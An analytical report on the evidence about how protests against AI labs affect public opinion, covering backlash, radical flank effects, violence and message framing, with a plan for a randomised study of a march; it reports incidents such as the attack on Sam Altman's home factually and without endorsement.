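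The Maven petition had more than 4,000 signatures at a company of roughly 85,000 people, or about 5 percent, which is close to the 4 percent that Trask estimated for "Pacing the Frontier" across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But Google's employees wanted their employer to drop one contract, against the wishes of its managers. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 had their managers' support and addressed their request to Washington, so their numbers and seniority don't show that they would put similar pressure on their own companies to pause.

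## Measuring backlash and the effect of disruptive or violent acts

Protests can also lead to backlash, a loss of support for a cause or group. Critics of the AI protests have warned of backlash more loudly since April 2026, when a man allegedly threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home.

Claims about backlash often confuse three outcomes: liking for the protesters, support for their cause, and willingness to join in. These can move in different directions. In April 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil blockaded refineries and oil depots to demand an end to new oil and gas projects. Social Change Lab commissioned three YouGov polls of about 2,000 people each, before, during and after most of the protests.

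| Outcome | 29 March, before | 19 April, after most protests |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the protests | Not asked | 18% for, 56% against |
| Support for the group's goals, from 1 to 7 | 4.61 | 4.67 |
| Willing to take part in climate activism | 8.7% | 11.3% |

The table would let an opponent argue that the blockades backfired (first row) and an organiser argue that they worked (third row). The questions about goals did not mention Just Stop Oil, so they measured support for the cause separately from feelings about the group.

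### Experiments on extreme tactics

The best-known evidence of backlash comes from *The activist's dilemma*, by Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020). They call a protest extreme if people see it as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. In six experiments, people read about protesters who used either moderate or more extreme tactics. The protesters included animal rights campaigners, opponents of abortion and opponents of Donald Trump. According to Psyciencia, the experiments had 3,399 participants in total.

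Extreme tactics lowered support for the movement in all six experiments and for its central cause in five. In one experiment, participants read about an invented animal rights group. Average support was 3.07 when the group marched peacefully and 2.60 when it took unlawful action, such as breaking into a testing facility. Support was 2.62 when its actions were even more extreme, so most of the drop came with the move from peaceful marching to unlawful action.

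Even conservatives became less supportive of anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. The researchers also surveyed 121 activists, and all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics. These activists expected such tactics to increase public support, so an organiser's forecast is a poor measure of backlash.

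Because chance decided who read which description, the descriptions must have caused the differences. But each participant read about one protest and answered questions straight away. Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objects that this design gives every protest the same audience, whereas radical actions usually get far more coverage. What matters to a movement is

total effect = (people reached) × (average effect per person)

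Suppose a march reaches 10,000 people and wins over 2 percent of them, or 200, while a blockade reaches 500,000 and wins over 0.5 percent, or 2,500. If the blockade instead puts off 0.5 percent, it loses 2,500 people, and more coverage increases the loss. Ozden's objection therefore holds only if extreme protest is less persuasive than a march but still better than no protest.

The preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* includes a control condition, which a comparison between only moderate and extreme protest lacks, so it can test whether extreme protest reduces support or just gains less than moderate protest. Compared with the control condition, reading about actions such as blocking public transport or damaging infrastructure reduced support for the group, willingness to join the climate movement and support for climate policies such as a carbon tax.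 More extreme actions caused larger drops.

Other researchers found a narrower backlash. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes a study in which Nylund and colleagues had 178 Australian psychology students and 511 British adults read about either a peaceful rally or activists who blockaded and spray-painted property. The extreme version hurt the activists' image, but the team found no evidence that it reduced support for the wider movement or for climate action.

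That result may partly reflect the sample size. If half of the British participants read each version, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much answers vary) or more. A smaller loss of support for the cause could easily have gone undetected.

### How a radical group affects a moderate one

The radical flank effect is the change in support for a moderate group caused by the acts of a more extreme one. Support could rise if the radical group makes the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or fall if it makes the whole movement look dangerous.

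*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, one on animal rights with 1,116 Americans and one on climate with 1,656. Each participant first read about one group, whose tactics and agenda the researchers varied independently. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group. In the climate experiment, the first group's radical tactics were damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones and bottles at employees' cars.

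| Rating of the moderate group | First group peaceful | First group radical |
|---|---|---|
| Support, animal rights (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Support, climate (100-point scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act for it, climate (100-point scale) | 48.9 | 53.1 |

Radical tactics increased support for the moderates in both experiments, by about 0.14 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, about 56 percent of people who read about the radical tactics would rate the moderates above the average rating given by the other participants, compared with 50 percent if the tactics had no effect. The radicals lost support, and participants' views on the broader cause did not measurably change.

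A radical agenda alone did not increase support for the moderates, so Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence would do little to make PauseAI look moderate. Stop AI's blockades might have that effect.

Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favours this result, because participants read about the two groups one after the other, which sharpens the contrast. Participants also knew that the groups were separate. If opponents persuaded the public that the two were one group, the benefit could shrink or turn into harm.

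The evidence from other studies is mixed. The preprint on extreme climate tactics found no increase in support for a more moderate climate group. But Ostarek and colleagues at Social Change Lab did find an increase outside the laboratory, when they surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after a wave of Just Stop Oil protests later in 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.4 to 53.7 percent, according to the *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* from Climate Emergency Fund, which funds climate protests.

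The increase was associated with greater awareness of Just Stop Oil (p = 0.004). This suggests a radical flank effect, but people were not randomly assigned to hear about the protests. Following climate news more closely that month might have made someone both more aware of Just Stop Oil and warmer towards Friends of the Earth.

### Surveys around real protests

Surveys avoid the artificial setting of an experiment. Respondents heard about the Just Stop Oil protests, if at all, through their usual newspapers and friends. On 19 April, 38 percent of respondents had heard nothing about them.

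The April surveys are fairly good evidence that there was no large immediate backlash against the cause. The change in support for the group's goals had a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.10 standard deviations, so any fall was probably small. But these are before-and-after comparisons, so they include the effects of whatever else happened in those three weeks. Extinction Rebellion was also protesting, and the war in Ukraine dominated the news and pushed up fuel prices. If the war was reducing support for ending oil extraction, the protests could have increased support even though the surveys showed little change.

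The evidence that the protests made people more willing to act is weaker. The p-value for the survey's overall activism score was 0.02, but it rose to 0.09 after Social Change Lab corrected for testing multiple outcomes. The group converted the rise from 8.7 to 11.3 percent into 1.7 million people, but it seems to have applied the percentage to Britain's whole population, including children. The number for adults alone is closer to 1.4 million. Saying that one is likely to act is also much easier than acting, and respondents were no more willing than before to volunteer, donate or join in civil disobedience.

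The measured effect of a disruptive protest can depend on when people are surveyed. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* describes an experiment with 4,757 people who already cared more than average about animals. It found that disruptive protests, such as blockades of KFC drive-throughs, could make their attitudes towards animals less favourable and reduce their willingness to help. Separate research by the same group found that the initial backlash against disruptive animal rights protests did not last.

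An analyst who surveys people only in the week after a blockade may mistake brief irritation for a lasting loss of support. Social Change Lab does not know how long such effects last, and warns that they could accumulate if protests are frequent. The analyst needs at least one later survey, ideally of the same people.

### Violence and votes in the 1960s

Few experiments can teach us much about the effects of serious violence, because reading about it on a screen is very different from living through it. The best-known historical evidence comes from Omar Wasow, a political scientist who studied Black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s. For the presidential elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972, he compared voting in counties that had a protest within 100 miles in the previous two years with voting in counties that did not.

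Wasow found that in counties at least 90 percent white, a nearby nonviolent protest raised the Democratic vote share by about 1.6 percentage points, while a nearby violent one lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points. He treated the Democrats as the party closer to the protesters' aims, so the violence apparently helped the protesters' opponents.

Places with violent protests may have differed from others in ways that also affected their votes. Wasow therefore used rain as a natural experiment for the 137 violent protests that followed the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr. on 4 April 1968. Rain in the week after the killing prevented protests in some places. By this method, violence lowered the Democratic vote share by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points in heavily white counties. In placebo tests, rain earlier in April, or after the violence had mostly ended, did not predict the vote.

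Simpler comparisons of the same protests gave a loss of only 1.6 to 1.8 points, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. Wasow assumed a loss of about 2 points when he simulated the 1968 election without the violence, and the Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, won about 75 percent of the simulations.

Wasow thinks the effect worked through news coverage. Front-page headlines about civil rights increased with nonviolent protest, and headlines about riots increased with violence. The share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5 percent in late 1962 to 48 percent in mid-1963. By August 1967, about 41 percent named crime, riots or similar concerns.

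These numbers do not apply to AI protests. The political scientist Ryan Enos warned in Stanford Social Innovation Review that racial tension was near its peak in the 1960s, and that the destruction was far greater than in recent unrest. Wasow measured the effect of crowd violence in more than a hundred places, whereas AI-related violence has so far involved a few individuals. Researchers could still draw on his study by checking whether news coverage shifts from the protesters' grievance to public safety.

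### Blockades, threats and the attack on Altman's home

PauseAI and Stop AI split over illegal tactics. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US said of Stop AI's founders, "I kicked them out" (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). Stop AI went on to blockade OpenAI. In December 2025, police booked one founder, Guido Reichstadter, into jail for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away from the company's premises.

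The blockades were milder than most of the radical tactics in the experiments, which included vandalism and stone-throwing. Nobody appears to have surveyed the public or OpenAI's staff about the blockades. The experiments suggest the blockades made Stop AI less popular, but don't show by how much, or whether they helped PauseAI.

The threat of November 2025 was far more serious. OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Sam Kirchner, Stop AI's other founder, had threatened to go to the company's offices and "murder people". He had allegedly assaulted one of the group's leaders during an internal dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. In April 2026 he was still missing. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025. Kirchner is clearly linked to a protest group because he co-founded it, but the available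 accounts describe him as breaking with its policy, not acting on its behalf.

The attack on Altman's home has a much weaker link. *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate on 10 April 2026. About an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to smash the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. He had a manifesto that warned of human extinction from AI. Two days later, police arrested two other people after someone fired a gun near Altman's property. It was unclear whether Altman was the target, so an analyst should record that shooting separately.

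Moreno-Gama had used the online forums of both PauseAI and Stop AI. PauseAI said he posted 34 messages on its public Discord server over two years, none of which explicitly called for violence, though one from December 2025 read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Stop AI said he asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Goldman reports no evidence that either group directed or encouraged him.

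Whether the movement's rhetoric influenced him is a separate question. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, argued that apocalyptic warnings can radicalise young, anxious followers even without a call for violence. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argued that nonviolent organising gives such people something else to do. Both effects are plausible and could occur at the same time in different people.

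One man's case cannot show which effect is larger. Nolan points out that lab executives have warned for years that AI might cause human extinction, so the man could have picked up the idea without visiting a protest group's forum. Process tracing would require his messages, his reading and his own account, some of which may come out in court.

### What changed after the attack

The polls cited in news reports that week cannot measure the attack's effect. NBC News found that 26 percent of American voters viewed AI positively and 46 percent negatively, but it had polled them in March. Gallup found that the share of young people angry about AI had risen from 22 to 31 percent, but its poll was published the week before Nolan wrote and described a change over the previous year.

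Pew's June 2026 survey came after the attack and found no drop in concern about AI. But Pew did not ask about protesters, so the survey cannot show whether people came to like them less.

There is no usable series of membership figures either. PauseAI has not published its monthly counts of volunteer applications from around April. Sizemore said some Stop AI members felt anxious about being associated with the attack, and that anxiety may have kept people away. But the July march in San Francisco drew at least as many people as the one in March, according to published counts. A large loss of active supporters is therefore unlikely, although the July crowd might have been bigger without the attack.

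The attack affected what PauseAI US had to talk about. Elmore was travelling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when reporters started asking her about it. To measure this effect, an analyst could compare the share of articles about PauseAI that mention violence before and after 10 April.

Neither Goldman nor Nolan names a politician who changed position on AI policy because of the attack. By September, the heads of several labs had endorsed a slower pace of development. Other events explain that shift better, but it shows that the attack had not made the subject too controversial for them to discuss.

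### Hunger strikes

Studies of disruption are a poor guide to hunger strikes. The strikers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind blocked nobody, damaged nothing and endangered only themselves, so the strikes were hardly extreme by Feinberg and colleagues' definition. Most people would still find a three-week fast more startling than a march. An experiment that compares marches with vandalism does not show whether fasting makes onlookers sympathetic or uneasy.

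The only direct evidence on the hunger strikes at the labs is their long-lasting press coverage and Reichstadter's influence on Michaël Trazzi. There appears to be no survey of how the public or lab employees saw them. An assessor should put hunger strikes in their own category rather than group them with blockades.

### Would a mass movement help or harm AI safety policy?

The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that even a peaceful mass movement would probably do harm. He published it shortly before the September 2025 hunger strikes drew attention.

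He expects arguments about losing control of AI to attract too few people, so the movement will have to draw on worries about jobs, the environment and big technology companies. Those worries could then become its main focus. He also thinks good safety policy has to change as the technology does, while a movement needs a fixed and simple demand. A campaign for a pause at the level of GPT-4, for example, would be unworkable by now. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but there is no such count for reductions in the risk of extinction.

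His other arguments concern reputation. He says politicians take public worry seriously when it looks spontaneous, but may dismiss it if they learn that funders helped organise it. Opponents can also blame expert groups for whatever protesters do. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates who are clearly distinct from them, but doubts that AI safety groups could stay distinct, partly because they share funders. He prefers narrowly focused organisations such as Encode, one of the nonprofits behind the employees' petition of July 2026.

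PauseAI organisers da Rui and Fournes answer the general objection without naming Leicht. They argue that politicians who privately accept the case for safety still need visible public support before they can act, and say that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told them this at their Brussels conference. They regard the pause as a means to an end and say they would back a better policy if one emerged. To keep the group from being taken over, the central organisation requires local chapters to follow a charter and can withdraw their right to use PauseAI's name.

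They largely share Leicht's concern about violence. They say an association with it would be "catastrophic" if the movement reacted too slowly, and they promise to publicly disown anyone who advocates it. Simpson and colleagues' results give some support to that policy, since moderates should benefit most when the public sees them as separate from radicals. But PauseAI cannot control whether the public sees it that way. Its name resembles Stop AI's, Stop AI's founders came from PauseAI, and PauseAI's largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, which also works on AI policy.

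Events since Leicht wrote support parts of both arguments. The protests have attracted people with many different grievances, and critics used the attack on Altman's home against peaceful groups, as he predicted. There is no sign yet that expert groups have lost a policy as a result. PauseAI has kept the same demand since 2023, which is evidence against a takeover of the group but does not show that it could change course if it had to.

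Evidence on politicians is more relevant here than evidence on the public. In a Belgian experiment by Wouters and Walgrave, which Climate Emergency Fund summarises, politicians moved closer to protesters' positions after seeing hypothetical news reports of demonstrations. Large and united protests had the most influence. This supports both PauseAI's view that visible numbers matter and Leicht's worry about a movement whose members want different things.

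A similar experiment could test the two positions directly. Researchers would send the same AI safety proposal to many legislative offices and randomly choose which covering letters mention PauseAI's support. If the mention made offices more likely to agree to a meeting or back the proposal, that would strengthen PauseAI's case. A negative effect would strengthen Leicht's. Repeating the experiment after a violent incident would show whether politicians hold peaceful groups responsible for it.

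## Planning a study before the next protest

Evidence on the effects of the lab protests is missing largely because nobody started collecting data before the protests took place. A survey of employees after a protest needs an earlier survey for comparison, and a rise in sign-ups is hard to interpret without knowing the normal rate. Organisers who plan ahead can also choose at random whom to invite, which an outside researcher cannot do for them.

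The plan here is for one march, on a working day, past the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### Registering the plan

Advance registration means filing a dated plan with a public registry, such as the Open Science Framework, before collecting any data. Researchers can still change the plan, but readers will see that they did. Ben Kenward of Oxford Brookes University registered a study of how Extinction Rebellion's disruption of London in 2019 affected public opinion, so researchers can do this even for a protest that somebody else organises. Registries usually let researchers keep a plan private for a while, which stops labs and marchers from adjusting their behaviour to it.

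The plan should state the outcomes, the time windows and the result that would count against an effect. Without the first two, a search through enough numbers will find something. If a march has no effect at all, and an analyst tests five independent outcomes at the usual 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

Three possible time windows for each outcome make 15 tests, and the chance of at least one false positive can rise to 54 percent. The simplest remedy is to name one main outcome and treat the others as secondary, with a stricter significance threshold for them, such as 1 percent.

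The organisers should write down, as a number, the smallest effect that would justify their work, and agree that the protest did not achieve it if the whole confidence interval lies below that number. They should not count "no significant change" as evidence against an effect, because a small study seldom finds a significant change even when there is one.

| Outcome | Baseline | Measure | Window | Main confounder | Counts against an effect |
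|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Comparable weeks without a protest, ending before the publicity starts | Original articles on AI risk; share that state the demand correctly | 14 days | Other AI news that week | A rise no larger than on most placebo dates |
| Recruits | Supporters whom the organisers did not phone | Share still active | 6 months | The phone call itself | Interval wholly below the registered minimum |
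| Lab statements | Each lab's posts and interviews over the previous 90 days | Place on the scale from silence to changed conduct, coded with dates removed | 90 days | A safety incident or new regulation | No change, or the same change at labs off the route |
| Employee views | Survey two weeks before | The same employees' answers; share who noticed the march | 2 weeks | Statements by their own chief executive | Hardly anyone noticed |
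| Local opinion | Poll of San Francisco adults the week before | Support for a conditional pause among the same people | 1 week and 3 months | National news | A change no larger than in a comparison city |

The outcome in the recruits row should be the main one, because it is the only one with a comparison group formed at random. The local poll is the weakest measure, because it could only rule out a shift much larger than one march is likely to cause. Social Change Lab's *Disruptive climate protests in the UK* is a reasonable model for the poll, with a later round added.

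Researchers can learn more about opinion by randomising who reads the coverage. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* describes a registered trial that did this for British environmental protests. The team collected every mainstream news article on disruptive protests over two years and drew 100 at random, giving articles with more readers a higher chance of selection. It then compared 2,573 people who had just read one of the articles with 649 who had not, and found that those who had read one were more likely to mention the environment as an important issue. Groups of that size can reliably detect a difference of about 6 points. The same design would work for a lab march with a few dozen articles, but it would measure only the effect on people who read the coverage, and most people in the city will not read it.

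### What organisers can randomise

The organisers control the supporter list, the volunteers and the leaflets, so they can assign all three by lot.

Organizers can randomize invitations. Volunteers rarely have time to phone every supporter, and if they can phone only half, choosing that half at random doesn't reduce turnout. Callers should all use one script and give everyone the same estimate of the crowd or none, because expectations about turnout can affect who comes. In *Free-Riding for Future*, a field experiment on climate protest, Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert (2021) found "strategic substitutability", meaning that people are less inclined to join when they expect others to.

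Leafleting can follow a random timetable. Suppose volunteers leaflet one lab's office on each of the six Tuesdays before the march, visiting each of three labs twice in random order. There are 6!/(2! × 2! × 2!) = 90 possible timetables. The analyst must be able to count the outcome for all three labs every week, such as how many of each lab's employees register for a confidential briefing. If the difference between leafleted and other weeks is larger under the real timetable than under any of the other 89, the p-value is 1/90, or 0.011. Employees who keep a leaflet for two weeks before acting on it, or pass it to a friend at another lab, will make the effect look smaller than it is.

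The message is the easiest thing to vary. Volunteers can shuffle two versions of a leaflet, each with its own web address, into one stack. Distinguishing a 2 percent response rate from a 1 percent rate takes about 2,300 leaflets of each version, which is a lot to hand out in one afternoon but manageable over six weeks.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A group has 2,000 supporters near San Francisco. An outside researcher removes duplicates from the list and draws 1,000 people for volunteers to phone. The other 1,000 get only the newsletter that goes to everybody. Before the first call, the organisers register that they expect phoning to raise the share of people still active after six months by at least 5 percentage points.

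Volunteers check names at the march, and the group's records show who is active six months later.

| Result | Phoned | Not phoned | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came to the march | 120 (12%) | 40 (4%) | 8 points (5.6 to 10.4) |
| Active after six months | 70 (7%) | 50 (5%) | 2 points (−0.1 to 4.1) |

The intervals come from

difference ± 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

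where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares in the two groups and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the group sizes. Everyone stays in the group the lottery put them in, including people who never picked up the phone. Dropping them would leave a phoned group made up of unusually keen supporters.

The calls clearly brought people to the march. Their effect on later activism is uncertain. The whole interval lies below 5 points, so the organisers' registered expectation was wrong, but a smaller benefit is still possible. The researcher would need about 2,200 people in each group to reliably detect a true difference of 2 points. PauseAI receives about 200 volunteer applications a month worldwide, so one city's list will probably be too short, and organisers would have to repeat the experiment at several marches.

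Dividing the two differences gives the effect of attending, as in the Tea Party study:

2 / 8 = 0.25

Among people who marched because of a call, marching turned one in four into a lasting activist. This estimate assumes that the call affected later activism only by getting people to march. A friendly conversation alone might keep someone involved, so it is better to call the comparison group too, about something else.

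If the organisers had relied on their check-in sheet, they would have got a very different answer. Suppose 80 of the 160 people who marched were active six months later, compared with 40 of the 1,840 who stayed away. The gap between those rates, 50 percent and 2 percent, is almost twice the estimated effect of attending. Much of it exists because the 40 people who came without a call were already the most committed.

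### The Hong Kong experiment

The closest published experiment used payments instead of invitations. In *Persistent Political Engagement* (2021), Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues randomly offered some Hong Kong university students payment to help estimate the crowd size at an antiauthoritarian march, which gave them an indirect incentive to attend. J-PAL's *The Role of Protest Experience and Social Networks in Protest Movements* reports a sample of 849 students and lists the trial's registration number and public data. The researchers also varied how many students received the offer in each group taking the same subject in the same year.

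Students given an incentive to attend one protest went to more protests later, but only if enough of their social circle had also received the incentive. In an earlier version of the paper, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2019) reported that the effect was visible a year later, though the students' political beliefs and preferences had not changed. Protest had apparently become something they did with friends. Noam Yuchtman, one of the researchers, told the American Economic Association that you build lasting commitment "through social groups".

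For a lab march, this is a reason to draw whole groups of friends or local chapters instead of individuals. It also stops people who got a call from bringing along friends who were supposed to be in the comparison group. The cost is a larger sample, because people in the same group tend to behave alike. The number needed grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* is how strongly its members' outcomes correlate. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.45, and the 2,200 people in each half of the worked example become about 3,200.

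Lab protesters should copy the random assignment but not the payment, because critics could say the crowd was hired, whatever the money was for. The effect may also differ in size, since the Hong Kong students were joining a movement against an authoritarian government and had far more at stake than marchers in San Francisco do.

### Social Change Lab's message experiment

Organizers can use a survey to test some messages before printing leaflets. In its proposal on Manifund, Social Change Lab planned to show people messages about different AI harms, such as job losses, warfare, surveillance and extinction, and compare the effects. Of the $52,750 budget, $13,175 was for recruiting about 1,600 participants for experiments with eight conditions, and most of the rest was six months' salary for the lead researcher.

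The design's best feature is that it measures behaviour as well as intentions. Participants would say how willing they were to act and then get the chance to sign a petition or join a campaign group. The experiment by Battiston and colleagues showed that a study measuring only intentions could badly mislead organisers.

The sample is too small for eight conditions. With 200 people in each, the smallest detectable change is about 14 percentage points if half of people would act anyway. The largest shift in the Battiston experiment was 6.7 points, which this design would probably have missed. The design could identify a message with a very large effect but could not rank several moderately effective ones. Eight conditions also allow 28 pairwise comparisons, and one or two of those would look significant by chance alone.

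The problem is worse for rare behaviour. If 3 percent of people sign a petition after an ordinary message, about 10 percent would have to sign after a better one for a study with groups of 200 to reliably detect the difference. The proposal is also unclear about whether the 1,600 people are for each country or for the United States and Britain together. If 1,600 is the combined total, each condition has 100 people per country, and the smallest difference the study could reliably detect is about 20 percentage points.

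Using fewer conditions helps a great deal.

| Conditions | People in each, out of 1,600 | Smallest detectable difference | Total needed to detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 200 | 14 points | About 12,500 |
| 4 | 400 | 10 points | About 6,300 |
| 2 | 800 | 7 points | About 3,100 |

If the budget covers 1,600 people, each costs about $8. Detecting a 5-point difference would then cost roughly $103,000 with eight conditions and $26,000 with two. Organisers who have already narrowed the choice to two leaflets should test only those. Researchers who want to test many messages need a sample like the one in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026). It compared 17 ways to encourage climate advocacy among 31,324 Americans, or around 1,800 people for each, according to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging,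 Stanford research finds* (2026).

According to Manifund, the proposal had raised no money by early December 2025, about two weeks before it closed. Even so, results have appeared from a trial of 3,467 British adults that Social Change Lab ran in March 2026. The trial looks like a larger version of the proposal's British half, with 11 arguments instead of eight conditions. No American counterpart appears to have been published.

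Transcend's *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global* (2026), a reprint of an article by Social Change Lab, ranks the arguments in the familiar order, with environmental harm well ahead of jobs and extinction last. If each participant read one argument, there were about 315 people per argument, enough to detect a difference of about 11 points. The gap between the top and bottom arguments may well exceed that, but the published scores are on an index, so they do not show how many more people acted. The order of neighbouring arguments could easily be due to chance.

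Social Change Lab also reports that anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action. The study randomly assigned the arguments people read but not their level of anger, and people already inclined to act may get angrier. This result is therefore weaker evidence than the ranking.

### Other tests of how to frame AI risk

Trippenbach and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about extinction messages using a different method. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from 18, and asked which was most and which least compelling. Each person did this 15 times. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and existential risk ranked lowest. This method distinguishes between messages efficiently because each respondent sees every message about three times. But it measures only relative preference, so even the top message might not persuade anyone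 to act.

The two studies' findings on jobs are compatible, because the six themes Trippenbach and colleagues tested did not include the environment, the theme that did best in Britain. Wording also affects a theme's score. For example, one badly received line about an AI therapist lowered the average for the whole mental health theme.

How much an issue worries people is a poor substitute for either measure. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) cites Social Change Lab research in which AI-enabled warfare worried people most, and infers that warfare is the issue most likely to prompt protest. The March trial suggested that the environment was more likely to do so.

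All these studies test one harm at a time, whereas a leaflet can mention several. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moving on to the Hugging Face break-in, and ending with catastrophe. The firm based this order on focus groups in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial as they listened. Focus groups are useful for finding ideas, but the firm did not randomly assign anyone to hear the same points in another order. Organisers could test the order by printing two versions of a leaflet, one opening with jobs and the other with extinction, both ending with the same demand for a conditional pause.

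The web form for each leaflet should also ask newcomers whether they support the pause, so that the analyst can count those who do.

### How such a study can go wrong

Researchers close to a movement, like organisers who assess themselves, have a reason to prefer good news. Social Change Lab does not organise the lab protests and has published peer-reviewed work, but its Manifund proposal included an offer to advise at least two AI advocacy groups, and its recent funders include the Climate Emergency Fund, which pays for protests. The article that announced the environmental result also contains an appeal to donors to support campaigns against data centres. According to the article, the Climate Emergency Fund has moved more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups working on data centres and AI. Trippenbach and colleagues include staff of the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, which work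 in advocacy and campaigning.

These ties don't show that the results are wrong, and the British trial was registered in advance, but someone without such ties should repeat the studies. In a study of a march, the organisers can make the calls and hand out the leaflets while an outsider does the random assignment, holds the assignment list and analyses the data. The organisers should not see results by group until data collection ends, or they may put extra effort into the group that is falling behind.

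A major news event on the day of the march, like the break-in at Hugging Face, does less damage to the randomised parts of the plan than to a before-and-after comparison, because the people volunteers phoned and the people they did not phone hear the same news. The event can still change what the study measures. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that during Social Change Lab's trial, anger about child safety surged in participants' written answers in the week when a scandal over sexualised images made by the chatbot Grok peaked. The registered plan should therefore list the events that would make the organisers postpone, and commit the analyst to publishing the results if they go ahead.

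Disappointing results often go unpublished, which can distort pooled estimates such as Dickens's. Registering a study at least leaves a record that it existed. A registered report is a stronger safeguard because a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the paper before anyone knows the results. If that takes too long, the organisers can sign a contract that lets the researcher post the results, whether or not they are favourable, within, say, nine months.

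Lab employees who answer a survey risk their jobs if their employer identifies them. Leaving out names is not enough, because other details can identify someone. For example, a company may have only one woman on its safety team who joined in 2025. The survey should ask for as few personal details as possible, record no IP addresses, and tell people to reply from their own devices. A list experiment hides individual answers further. To link each person's answers across the two rounds, respondents can make up a code that only they know. The researcher should publish no figure for a group of fewer than about ten people, and the protesters should never hold the raw data, because a court can order them to hand over any data they have.

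### Who could run it

A university team is the best choice to run the study, because its ethics board would have to approve the employee survey and its members' careers do not depend on the movement's success. Such teams already work with protesters. LSE says its researchers designed their field experiment with Extinction Rebellion, whose adverts they could randomise. A study of a lab march needs the same collaboration between researchers and organisers, with a written agreement on who controls the data.

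Funding for the study should come from someone with no stake in the result. That excludes the labs and the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest single funder. Public research councils are one alternative, and J-PAL lists the European Research Council as a partner in the Hong Kong study. Their grants take many months, so researchers would have to apply about a year before the march. A private foundation could provide money faster, and would be suitable if it funds neither the protesters nor the companies and gives up any right to approve the findings.

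The study need not cost much. Social Change Lab's budget put six months of a lead researcher's time at $36,825, and volunteers can make the phone calls. Polling 2,000 people before the march and another 2,000 after it would add about $33,000, at about $8 each, and probably more if the sample comes from a single city. If money is short, the local poll should be cut first.
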